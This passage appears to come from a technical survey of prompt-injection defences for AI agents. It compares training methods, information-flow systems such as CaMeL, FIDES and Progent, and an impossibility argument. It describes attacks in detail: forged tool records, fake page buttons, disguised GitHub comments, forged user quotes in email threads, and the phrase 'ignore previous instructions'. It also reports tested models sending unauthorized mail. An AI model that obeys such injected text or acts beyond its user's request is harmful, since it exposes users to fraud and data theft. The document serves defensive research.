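Most of these methods reward the agent for the outcome of a whole run. In CoER, the agent gets 1 for completing the user's task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The small penalty discourages the agent from avoiding attacks by doing nothing. RETA, by He and colleagues, also rewards written reasoning about whether each action follows from the user's request. They found that an attacker could get past filters by rewording a command to forward a report as a statement that the morning's meeting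 had highlighted the need to forward it. The user's request is a more stable basis for checking actions because rewording the injection doesn't change it.

Like SecPO, RAISED trains a model to behave as the undefended model does on the clean input, but it doesn't use pairs of responses. At each token, the model learns to match the undefended model's next-token probabilities on the clean input, whether its own context is clean or contains an injection. Dhouib and colleagues designed RAISED to avoid a side effect of preference training. For example, one defended model was asked to change a password without further help from the user, but it asked the user for the verification code instead of using the one its tools had returned. On ordinary questions, RAISED changed the model's next-token probabilities about 30 times less than DPO did, as measured by KL divergence.

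| Method | Attacker in training | Main training signal | Attacker in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISED | Frozen copy of the model | Match clean-input probabilities | Fixed attacks | ASR 39.5% → 1.0% |
| RETA | Trained once | Outcome and reasoning | Six adaptive attacks, 40 cases per model | Average ASR 2.9% and 3.8% on two models |
| ARLAS | Trained with the agent | Outcome | Fixed attacks | ASR about 1 point lower |
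| CoER | Trained with the agent | Outcome, then imitation | Trained attacker that adapts within a run | ASR 41.3% → 0.2% |
| AdvSim2Real | Trained with the agent | Outcome | New attacker, one injection per run | Task completion 23.0% → 30.7% |

These results can't be used to rank the methods because the tests differ too much. RAISED's 1.0% and the ARLAS figure that Chen and colleagues report both come from fixed attacks on AgentDojo. Meta-SecAlign also had a low rate against fixed attacks (2.2% on Qwen), but the adaptive search raised it to 78.8%.

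CoER's attacker adapts during a run, but it doesn't get hundreds of fresh attempts at the same case, so 0.2% isn't comparable to an ASR@800. Training the agent by reinforcement learning against fixed templates reduced the ASR from 41.3% to 31.0%, and training it together with the attacker reduced it to 25.8%. The ASR fell to 0.2% after the agent then learned to imitate 5,760 runs, many of them under attack, in which two other models completed their tasks safely. In the paper's controlled comparisons, this last stage worked better when the joint training came first.

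AdvSim2Real measures whether the agent finishes the user's task, not whether the attacker gets it to take a particular action. After training, the agent completed 81.3% of tasks without an attack but only 30.7% under attack from Kimi-K3, a model not used in training. The score also partly reflects general ability. Against the attackers saved from training, practice on ordinary tasks alone raised completion from 48.1% to 54.3%, and training against attacks then raised it to 57.5%.

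### Attack diversity

Rewarding an attacker only for success doesn't encourage it to find new tricks once one works. An agent that has learned to resist a thousand versions of "the user's task is already complete" may still fall for an injection disguised as an item on a to-do list. This matters less for images. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached adversarial images with similar loss from many random starting points, so one attack could reasonably represent the others.

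In November 2026, PIPETTE tested whether training on a larger collection of successful attacks produces a more robust agent. It ran two attackers trained by reinforcement learning (RL), RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. It trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on each collection, using either RL or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which has the model copy its own actions from clean runs. It then tried three new attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases and recorded the highest of the three success rates. The table gives that rate, with the number of attacks in the collection in brackets. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

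| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, RL | 27.5% (4,282) | 47.5% (7,132) | 20.0% (8,299) |
| Qwen 4B, SFT | 15.0% (4,282) | 12.5% (7,132) | 2.5% (8,299) |
| Llama 8B, RL | 25.0% (1,671) | 27.5% (1,783) | 10.0% (2,112) |
| Llama 8B, SFT | 15.0% (1,671) | 20.0% (1,783) | 5.0% (2,112) |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet its collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, so the number of successful attacks was a poor guide to how useful they were for training. The evidence for a general rule is weak. The largest difference, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 cases against 11 out of 40 and could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.1 if the two groups are treated as independent). The other differences are one or two cases. PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's on Llama. On Qwen it was two thirds larger,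 and it gave a worse result with reinforcement learning and a slightly better one with fine-tuning. PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the best defence every time, so a large collection does no harm in itself.

The 40 cases were also unusually hard for the defender. The researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked in these cases against unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

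He and colleagues attribute the weaker defences partly to repetition. Both older attackers had some incentive to vary their text, but it depended on wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text, and *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* itself describes attackers gaming diversity rewards. PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead:

1. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
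2. The software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. One such strategy pretends that the current task is finished and then resets the agent's instructions.
3. When a new injection succeeds, another model grades how fully the known strategies explain it, from 0 to 1. The attacker's extra reward is 1 minus this grade.
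4. The software regularly rebuilds the set of strategies, so a new trick stops earning the extra reward once it becomes familiar.

A successful rewording of an old trick might get a grade of 0.9 and earn an extra 0.1, while a new trick with a grade of 0.2 would earn an extra 0.8. As a check, He and colleagues measured how well each collection's strategies explained a separate set of attacks that imitate chat markers. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.2, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. These results fit their explanation, but they haven't compared the grades with human judgments, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause. The collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled their text.

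The complete PIPETTE method also changes how the agent learns. Before acting, the agent has to check the latest tool result for instructions and confirm that each planned call serves the user's request. Training compares how likely each output token is when the agent is told to ignore the injection and when it is told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it get a higher reward. This identifies which tokens went wrong, which a single score for the whole run can't do. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of clean tasks, compared with 61.9% for the original model.

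### Low attack rates without a certificate

If the SecPO equation, π(·|*x*′) = π₀(·|*x*), held for every injection an attacker could write, it would be a very strong certificate, since no injection could change the model's behaviour. Training only pushes the model towards this equality on 19,157 examples, each with the best injection that one search found. As with images, that search gives a lower bound on the worst case, and no known method can calculate a useful upper bound for a model of this size. The attack success rates are therefore lower bounds on what a better attacker could achieve.

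The true attack success rate (ASR) may be higher than the measured rates, by an amount that depends on the attacker used. PIPETTE's version of Qwen3.6-27B had an ASR of 5.0% under a Genetic search on its 40 cases, compared with 8.8% for SecPO's version of the same base model, but the attacks differed. PIPETTE's search made at most 248 attempts with a 4-billion-parameter attacking model that had no instructions specific to the defence, while SecPO's made up to 800 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With samples this small, the two rates would be hard to tell apart even under the same attack. PIPETTE's highest rate, on GPT-OSS-20B, was 4 cases out of 40, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 24%.

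The gains over earlier training are still large, and they hold against the same kind of search that broke Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues released SecPO's weights, its training data and a cheaper version of the Genetic attack, so outsiders can now look for better attacks. Running the cheaper version on all 80 AgentDojo cases costs less than $200.

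## Restricting the agent's actions outside the model

A trained model may still follow an injection that nobody tried during testing, but the software around the model can block the resulting tool call. If the software of a summarizing assistant blocks all outgoing mail, no stranger's message can make the assistant forward anything, even if it completely misleads the model. This guarantee doesn't depend on training, though training is still useful as an additional layer.

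### Noninterference

Let *A*(*u*, *t*) be the tool calls that an agent carries out when the user's request is *u* and the untrusted text is *t*. The agent satisfies noninterference if

*A*(*u*, *t*) = *A*(*u*, *t*′) for all untrusted texts *t* and *t*′

Noninterference has nearly the same form as an image certificate, which guarantees that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) for every image *x*′ within a given distance of *x*. But noninterference has no distance limit, and *A* describes the whole system, including the software that executes the calls.

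Full noninterference is too strict for tasks like writing to Bob only if a client says the meeting has moved. A weaker claim leaves room for these:

for every untrusted text *t*, no call in *A*(*u*, *t*) is forbidden for the request *u*

Software can enforce the weaker claim by checking each call before running it. The proof holds for any model, just as the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier. Writing a rule that recognizes forbidden calls is still difficult, because either the user or an attacker may have requested the same email to Bob.

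### Information-flow labels

Labels let the software track whose instructions led to a tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

Data made from several sources is labeled with the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read a report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read an email, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary is also labeled untrusted if either source is untrusted.

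Two rules then decide whether a call may run:

- A call with consequences may run only if its choice of tool and its arguments come from trusted data.
- Data may go only to people on its list of readers.

The second rule alone limits the damage from an injection without stopping it. A planted instruction could still make the assistant send a message, but the message couldn't carry the user's private data to the attacker.

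In an ordinary agent, the first rule blocks far too much. Anything in the context may have influenced the model's output, so the software has to give the output the strictest label in the context. Once the assistant has read one email from a stranger, it can't send mail for the rest of the task.

### CaMeL on the email assistant

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models with different privileges. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the meeting time in the organizer's latest message and send it to bob@example.com.

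1. A planning model reads the request but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the time and sends it to Bob's address.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the message in a variable, with labels for its source and its permitted readers.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the time. The time inherits the message's labels.
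4. Before sending the mail, the interpreter checks the labels of the address and the text against a policy. The address came from the user, so it is trusted. If Bob may read the message, the mail goes out. If the policy forbids the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

If the message also contains an instruction to forward a password-reset email, only the quarantined model reads it. That model might return the wrong time, but it can't add a forwarding step to the program. The program's sequence of tools satisfies noninterference, but the text that Bob receives does not.

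Some information can still leak through side channels. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two that worked against their own system. For example, if a program contacts a public website only when a private email mentions a job offer, anyone who can see the website's traffic learns whether the email mentions one. A check on the data the program sends would miss this leak, because the program never sends the email itself.

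### FIDES

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, hides less from the planning model. The planner sees a tool result in full if the result wouldn't make the context's labels stricter. Otherwise it sees only the name of a variable holding the result, and it can pass that variable to other tools. For example, the planner can send the user's three latest emails to a colleague on Slack without reading them. To send a summary instead, it has a quarantined model write one and passes the summary on without reading it.

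FIDES can also handle tasks in which the next step depends on untrusted text. The planner sends the quarantined model a question, such as whether the meeting has moved, and the software restricts the answer, in this case to "yes" or "no". This answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, so a policy may let the planner act on it. An attacker who controls the message can decide whether Bob gets an email, but can't pass instructions to the planner. If a task needs ten such answers, the attacker can choose among up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

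Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data can't flow directly through tool calls to places an attacker can read. This property doesn't cover what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. They reject noninterference because it would essentially stop the agent from writing anything public after using a tool that may read secrets.

The proof treats the model as a deterministic function and assumes that the labels are correct. The second assumption is easy to violate because, according to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

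### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It doesn't track where data came from. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed.

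1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. This expands the policy and needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection that asks the agent to forward the inbox. If it fools the model into proposing a rule that allows outgoing mail, the change is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

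A solver, a program that decides logical questions, tells the two kinds of change apart. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow without approval, whatever the agent reads. This addresses a weakness described in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), where adversarial text in a tool result may cause an update to loosen the rules. Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that the initial policy was right or that the approver will refuse a bad expansion.

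On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion in this test, to simulate a careless user. That setting removes the guarantee, so the 1.0% measures how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules when it faced fixed attacks. The initial policy alone reduced the ASR to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a careful user would get few approval requests.

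The three systems guarantee different things and rely on different assumptions:

| System | What holds for every untrusted text | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The text can't add steps to the program, and every call satisfies the policy | Program, policy, labels, interpreter |
| FIDES | Every call satisfies the policy, and secrets don't flow directly to public places | Policy, labels, planner software |
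| Progent | The set of allowed calls doesn't grow without approval | Initial policy, approvals, solver |

### Later extensions

All three systems let a model read the tool descriptions when it plans or writes rules. *SPA* (2026), which extends this kind of planning to agents that persist across several requests, treats those descriptions as a separate target for attack. A malicious description can steer the planner towards a compromised tool before the agent has read any email or web page. Costa and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model by assuming that tool descriptions are trusted.

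*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as the monitor. This model never sees the raw untrusted text. It checks whether each proposed call suits the assistant's role, serves the user's request, and has arguments that match what the user specified. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 0.65% and a 1.45% loss in utility.

These results are empirical because the monitor relies on a model's judgements about meaning. If the monitor objects to a call, the agent revises it once and the software runs the revised call without a second check, so an attack that survives the revision succeeds. The tests used only hand-written attacks. In the AgentDojo part, six of the seven attacks succeeded in under 4% of cases even without a defence.

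### The cost in completed tasks

These systems block some legitimate calls and make planning harder. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested CaMeL and Progent on a newer model than the systems' designers had used. The table below shows their AgentDojo utility figures and two results reported by Narisetty and colleagues.

| System | Agent's model | Utility without it | Utility with it |
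|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Progent | GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Progent, under attack | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 27.1% |

CaMeL's strict mode also tracks indirect influence, for example when untrusted text determines which branch of a program runs. Choi and colleagues had extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer, which probably explains part of the large drop. CaMeL uses almost three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

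Costa and colleagues report that, with policy checks switched off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced utility by 6.3% compared with an ordinary planner. With the checks on for both, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1, a model trained to reason step by step. FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had appropriate policies. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner in the comparison, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough alone to prevent them.

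### An adaptive test of Progent

Most of the attack results for these systems come from fixed attacks, but in June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues published an adaptive test of Progent. (Shi and colleagues had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, with success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.)

Because Progent's check is deterministic, Narisetty and colleagues targeted the model that writes the rules. Their injection describes the malicious action as a harmless, already authorized step, in the hope that the model will add a rule allowing it. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule-writing model. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal and ran the test three times. The table gives average ASRs.

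| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack didn't defeat Progent, and the system's assumptions held at least as well under it as under the standard attack. The assumption that the policy is correct occasionally failed under both. Progent blocks everything its policy forbids, so each successful attack must have used calls the policy allowed.

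This is weak evidence that Progent would withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues tried one hand-written template, whereas the searches that broke earlier defences tried up to 800 candidates per case. Narisetty and colleagues also suspect that the template's polite wording, aimed at the rule-writing model, made the agent less likely to follow the injection. On Slack, the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is a fall from 13 successes to 5 in 120 trials, which were three runs of the same 40 cases. The workspace results are not evidence for or against Progent because the undefended agent ignored every injection there.

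Progent's drawbacks were clearer than its effect on security. It needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed far fewer tasks. This drop was smaller with GPT-5.2, which suggests that a stronger model might write better rules.

### Defences that withhold needed context

A defence can also achieve a low ASR by withholding information that the task requires. In their February 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of 41 published defences can't support context-dependent tasks because they treat the user's request as the only valid source of instructions.

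The survey's benchmark, AgentPI, consists of such tasks. Progent was one of the eight defences tested on it, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. With Progent, attacks that switch the agent to a different tool almost never succeeded, but utility fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defended agent took 79% as long as the undefended one because Progent often stopped tasks early.

Progent also did little against attacks that changed an argument, falsified the facts behind an "if" condition or distorted a calculation. In these cases, the attacker causes the agent to make a call that the rules allow. Wang and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or FIDES, so their figures don't apply directly to those systems. But planning from the request alone is bound to be difficult for an agent that operates a browser or a desktop, because it has to look at each screen to decide where to click next. Choi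 and colleagues note that tracking labels finely enough often reduces utility when an agent has to interpret large, unstructured content such as a web page.

### Agent data injection

Even if the agent makes only permitted calls, an attacker may be able to supply false values for them. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described agent data injection, a class of attacks that contain no instruction to the agent. The attacker's text imitates the format of a tool result, so the model treats it as trusted data, such as a message sender's name.

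Suppose an email tool returns each message as a record with a sender and a body. The attacker writes a body that appears to end the record and begin a second one, with Alice as the sender. Ordinary software would parse this as one message from the attacker, but the model may interpret it as two, one of them from Alice. If the user has asked the assistant to do what Alice says, it may then follow the attacker's instructions as if they were hers.

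Software normally prevents this kind of forgery by putting a backslash before each quotation mark in the body, so that the mark can't end the record. Language models don't parse formats so strictly. Despite the backslashes, the attack worked on six commercial models in 31% to 43% of cases. It also worked on GPT-5.2 in 39% of cases when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks.

Choi and colleagues also attacked real products. Some browser agents give the model a numbered list of the buttons on a page. An attacker could make such an agent buy a product by writing a review containing a fake "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, but not on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random identifiers that the attacker can't predict. An attacker could also get the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini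 CLI to run a command by posting a comment on a GitHub issue disguised as a maintainer's advice. These agents ask the user to approve commands, but the explanation they show repeats the model's mistake.

The researchers then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against several defences, with GPT-5.2 as the agent's model:

| Defence | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 50.0% |
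| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% |

Ordinary injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases in every setup, and in 0.2% with no defence. The undefended agent would therefore have looked safe in a test that used only those attacks.

The results for CaMeL show how much its protection depends on correct labels. With no policy, separating planning from reading prevented some attacks, but the quarantined model still extracted false values and the program used them. Normal mode should have caught more of these values, but an implementation bug removed the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value, so the policy check treated the attacker's data as trusted.

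Strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, but at the cost in utility given earlier. Part of the difficulty is that a model's answer must take the label of everything the model read. If the quarantined model reads a whole email to find out who sent it, its answer is untrusted, even though the mail server supplied the sender's name. Ordinary code can read the sender field directly and keep the trusted label, but it can't find a meeting time in a paragraph of text. If a task needs such a value for an important action, the policy has to accept untrusted data, ask the user or block the call. (A separate argument holds that no fixed policy can make this choice correctly in every case.)

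Some attacks don't need a forbidden call or a forged record. Shi and colleagues exclude from scope attacks that persuade an agent to prefer one valid product over another, because buying either is within the user's request. CaMeL likewise excludes attacks on the text the user reads, so a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary that the user may act on.

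## When untrusted text contains a legitimate request

People often want an assistant to act on requests that someone else has written. Suppose a finance manager tells her assistant to pay any travel refund that the department head has approved. An employee, Dana, then emails a request for €400 and says the department head has approved it. The assistant should pay only if this is true, but the email would read the same either way.

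In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use an email of this kind to argue that defences must either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests.

### Three goals for a defence

How a defence should handle Dana's email depends on its goal. Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, distinguish three:

1. Disregard injected content while carrying out the user's request.
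2. Process the content as data when the task requires it, without obeying it.
3. Follow an instruction in the content only if it is consistent with the user's request.

| Goal | The approval is real | The approval is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Doesn't pay (wrong) | Doesn't pay (right) |
| Process as data | Reports the claim, doesn't pay (delays a valid refund) | Reports the claim, doesn't pay (right, but may mislead the manager) |
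| Follow if authorized | Pays (right) | Pays if it believes the claim (wrong) |

The third goal limits what Dana can achieve. If she also asked for a list of customers, the assistant should refuse, because the manager authorized only refunds. But the assistant can't tell from the manager's authorization whether the department head really approved this refund.

SecPO's training data targets the first goal. Chen and colleagues think existing ways of building training data could help with the second, and consider the third unsolved. Their definition of prompt injection also excludes Dana's email, because under it the agent never has to work out from context which text to trust, and never has to follow an instruction in untrusted data. This makes the training problem well defined, but a real assistant will still receive emails like Dana's. SecPO's low attack success rates therefore don't refute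 the impossibility argument, which concerns a different problem.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that whether someone may pass on information depends on the norms of the setting. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from sharing information to taking actions. For the refund they are:

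- **Sender:** who made the request (Dana, or someone posing as her).
- **Receiver:** who gets the result (the owner of the bank account).
- **Subject:** whose data or interests are at stake (the company, since it pays).
- **Information type:** what the request is for (a payment of €400).
- **Transmission principle:** the conditions that make the action acceptable (the department head's approval and the manager's instruction).

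A false value for any one of these can make a wrong action look right, and many familiar injections work this way. Text that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and an attacker who writes "ignore previous instructions" claims authority they don't have.

An agent that gets all five parameters right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests. An attacker can target this judgement too, by writing that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting.

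### The impossibility argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context.
2. An attacker can describe a false context in which the action would be appropriate.
3. When the agent has to decide, it can't tell whether the description is true.

It follows that any fixed rule will either allow some attacks or block some legitimate requests.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian made this argument informally in May 2026. Their November revision adds a proof that also covers policies that decide partly at random. Consider two situations, one in which the approval is real and one in which an attacker invented it. The agent has exactly the same information in both, including the results of any checks it has made. If it pays with probability *p* in one situation, it must pay with probability *p* in the other, so

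*P*(pays the false request) + *P*(blocks the real request) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

When real and false payment requests look identical, an assistant pays both at the same rate. If it pays 30% of them, it pays 30% of the false ones and blocks 70% of the real ones. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The argument that image classifiers must trade accuracy for robustness also relied on two inputs that look identical.

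The proof is correct, but it assumes that two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. They predict that such cases will become more common as agents become more autonomous, but the theorem does not prove this.

The theorem also doesn't account for the cost of each error. Suppose that 1% of the requests the assistant can't tell apart are false, and that blocking a real one costs €5 in delays. Paying every €400 request then loses €4.00 per request on average, and blocking them all costs €4.95, so paying is better. For €4,000 requests, paying loses €40 on average, so the assistant should block them. A company can manage the trade-off by setting a payment limit this way, but it gets no guarantee, because attackers who learn the limit can send more false requests just below it.

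### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested detectors and models on 4,200 pairs of business emails generated by a language model. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a draft agreement. One version claims that company policy has already authorized the assistant to send acknowledgements, and the other only mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains typical injection phrases.

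The first test used AUROC to measure how well two versions of the PromptGuard filter could pick out the emails that claim authority. AUROC is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen email with the claim higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The older filter had an AUROC of 0.43 and the newer one 0.59.

In the second test, each model had a tool for sending mail and received one of the emails with one of two user requests. The restrictive request was only for a summary or something similar, and the permissive request was for a reply, so the model should have sent an email only in the permissive case. The table shows how often each model sent one.

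| Model | Restrictive, neutral email | Restrictive, claims authority | Permissive, neutral email | Permissive, claims authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Meta-SecAlign is the same Llama model with added training to resist injections, yet it sent unauthorized mail much more often than the original. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer tentative explanations, for example that the training targeted the typical wording of injections. They didn't test SecPO.

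These results show a serious weakness in both models, but they don't demonstrate the impossibility. The right action depended only on the user's request, so it was the same for both versions of the email. Deciding whether to send didn't require the distinction that the filters failed to make. A fixed rule against sending mail when the user has asked only for a summary would have been right every time, and software outside the model can enforce it. The false claim of authority also had little effect, raising Llama's rate by about four percentage points.

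A third test used 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public contest. The user asked for a summary and a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent any mail, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign only 54.6%. Training a model to disregard injected content can evidently make it worse at reporting that content.

### Searching for a convincing context

The original emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, to send unauthorized mail in only one scenario in 150 (0.67%). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the model rewrite the emails, using feedback from a judge on which parameters the target had got wrong. They allowed three separate searches per scenario, each with up to 15 emails. The attack success rate rose to 96.7%, and the first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

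The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread, which the attacking model's instructions had recommended. In one scenario, a user called Michelle asks for a summary of emails about staff training:

1. The original email claims that a colleague has cleared the assistant to confirm her team's attendance. The assistant warns Michelle that it has no such permission from her.
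2. The attacker adds a forged reply from Michelle, in which she writes that her assistant handles routine acknowledgements. The assistant now treats the quote as real and offers to send a confirmation, but waits for her answer.
3. A new forgery mentions automated responses to "standard HR stuff". The assistant decides that a confirmation for an audit is too formal to count and leaves it to Michelle.
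4. The next forgery specifically mentions training confirmations, and the email adds that other department heads have already replied. The assistant sends the confirmation.

The best emails also worked on other models without further changes. Gemini 3 Pro sent unauthorized mail in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

Attacks that rely only on persuasion seem harder to carry out. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacking model not to invent permissions or quotes, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, but they treat that figure as exploratory because the attacking model sometimes broke the rule.

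### Checking the claim another way

The third premise, that the agent can't check the context, is the easiest to challenge. Software could check Michelle's forged reply, for example, by looking in her sent mail, where a real reply would normally be. The test assistant had a tool for sending mail but none for searching it, and it was instructed not to ask the user before sending. The 96.7% therefore measures how easily a model accepts a forged quote it can't check.

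A signed approval would settle most of the uncertainty about the refund. The department head's signature has to cover the payee, the amount and a request number, and the software has to accept each number only once. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse a real approval for another payment. A signature still can't show that the department head had the right facts when signing.

The assistant can also ask the user, although this takes time and makes it less autonomous. Ten of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues surveyed rely on users to state what they want through specific actions, such as writing policies or granting permissions. They consider it an open question how willing and able users are to do this. Confirmation also fails if the user sees only the model's account of the action, as the attacks on coding agents in the previous section showed. The software should therefore display the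 actual payee and amount.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that checks like these can resolve the ambiguity in individual cases, but reply that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can invent an unlimited number of contexts. A defender doesn't have to check every story, which makes this less of a problem. The company can instead require an entry in its approval system for every refund. The assistant then uses Dana's email only to find the right entry, however persuasive the email is. If the department head approved the refund in conversation, the assistant will wrongly refuse to pay until someone records the approval.

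The argument is stronger where no such record exists. An assistant might read that a client will leave unless it confirms a meeting today, and it can't check that claim in a database. If it can't reach the user either, it has to risk acting on a false claim or ignoring a true one.

Users can prevent some mistakes by stating limits clearly. In another experiment, each of 100 email threads combined an internal task the user had authorized with an unauthorized outside message. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%.

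An agent can also learn the limits of its authority from past requests. In 300 scenarios where a user had loosely delegated some work, three models carried out a request outside that work 30% to 36% of the time. After the models saw earlier legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for the other two. But an attacker who can influence the early requests may be able to teach the agent the wrong limits.

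### The cost of ignoring too much

Most benchmarks give little idea of how much an agent loses by ignoring what it reads. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, compared with all 60 tasks in its own benchmark. The 60 tasks involve shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, and take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

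Every task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party that the agent has to act on. A shop's checkout page may include an instruction to verify the account with a one-time password sent by email. In another task, the user says John has emailed about updating a code repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions.

The table shows results for GPT-4o. The attacks use AgentDojo's fixed template.

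| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No defence in the table combines a low ASR with the utility of the undefended agent. PIGuard often classifies helpful instructions as attacks. PromptGuard 2 does well until it detects an injection, then discards the whole tool result, including any information the task needs. Progent has trouble choosing the right permissions from a large set of tools, and its errors accumulate over long tasks. DRIFT also sets its limits from an initial plan, but it can revise them as the agent works, which preserves more utility.

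CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks because it fixes its plan in advance and every task in that benchmark requires a change of plan. With a stronger model, its normal mode completed most of AgentDojo's tasks, so how much utility it loses in practice depends on how many of a user's tasks need replanning.

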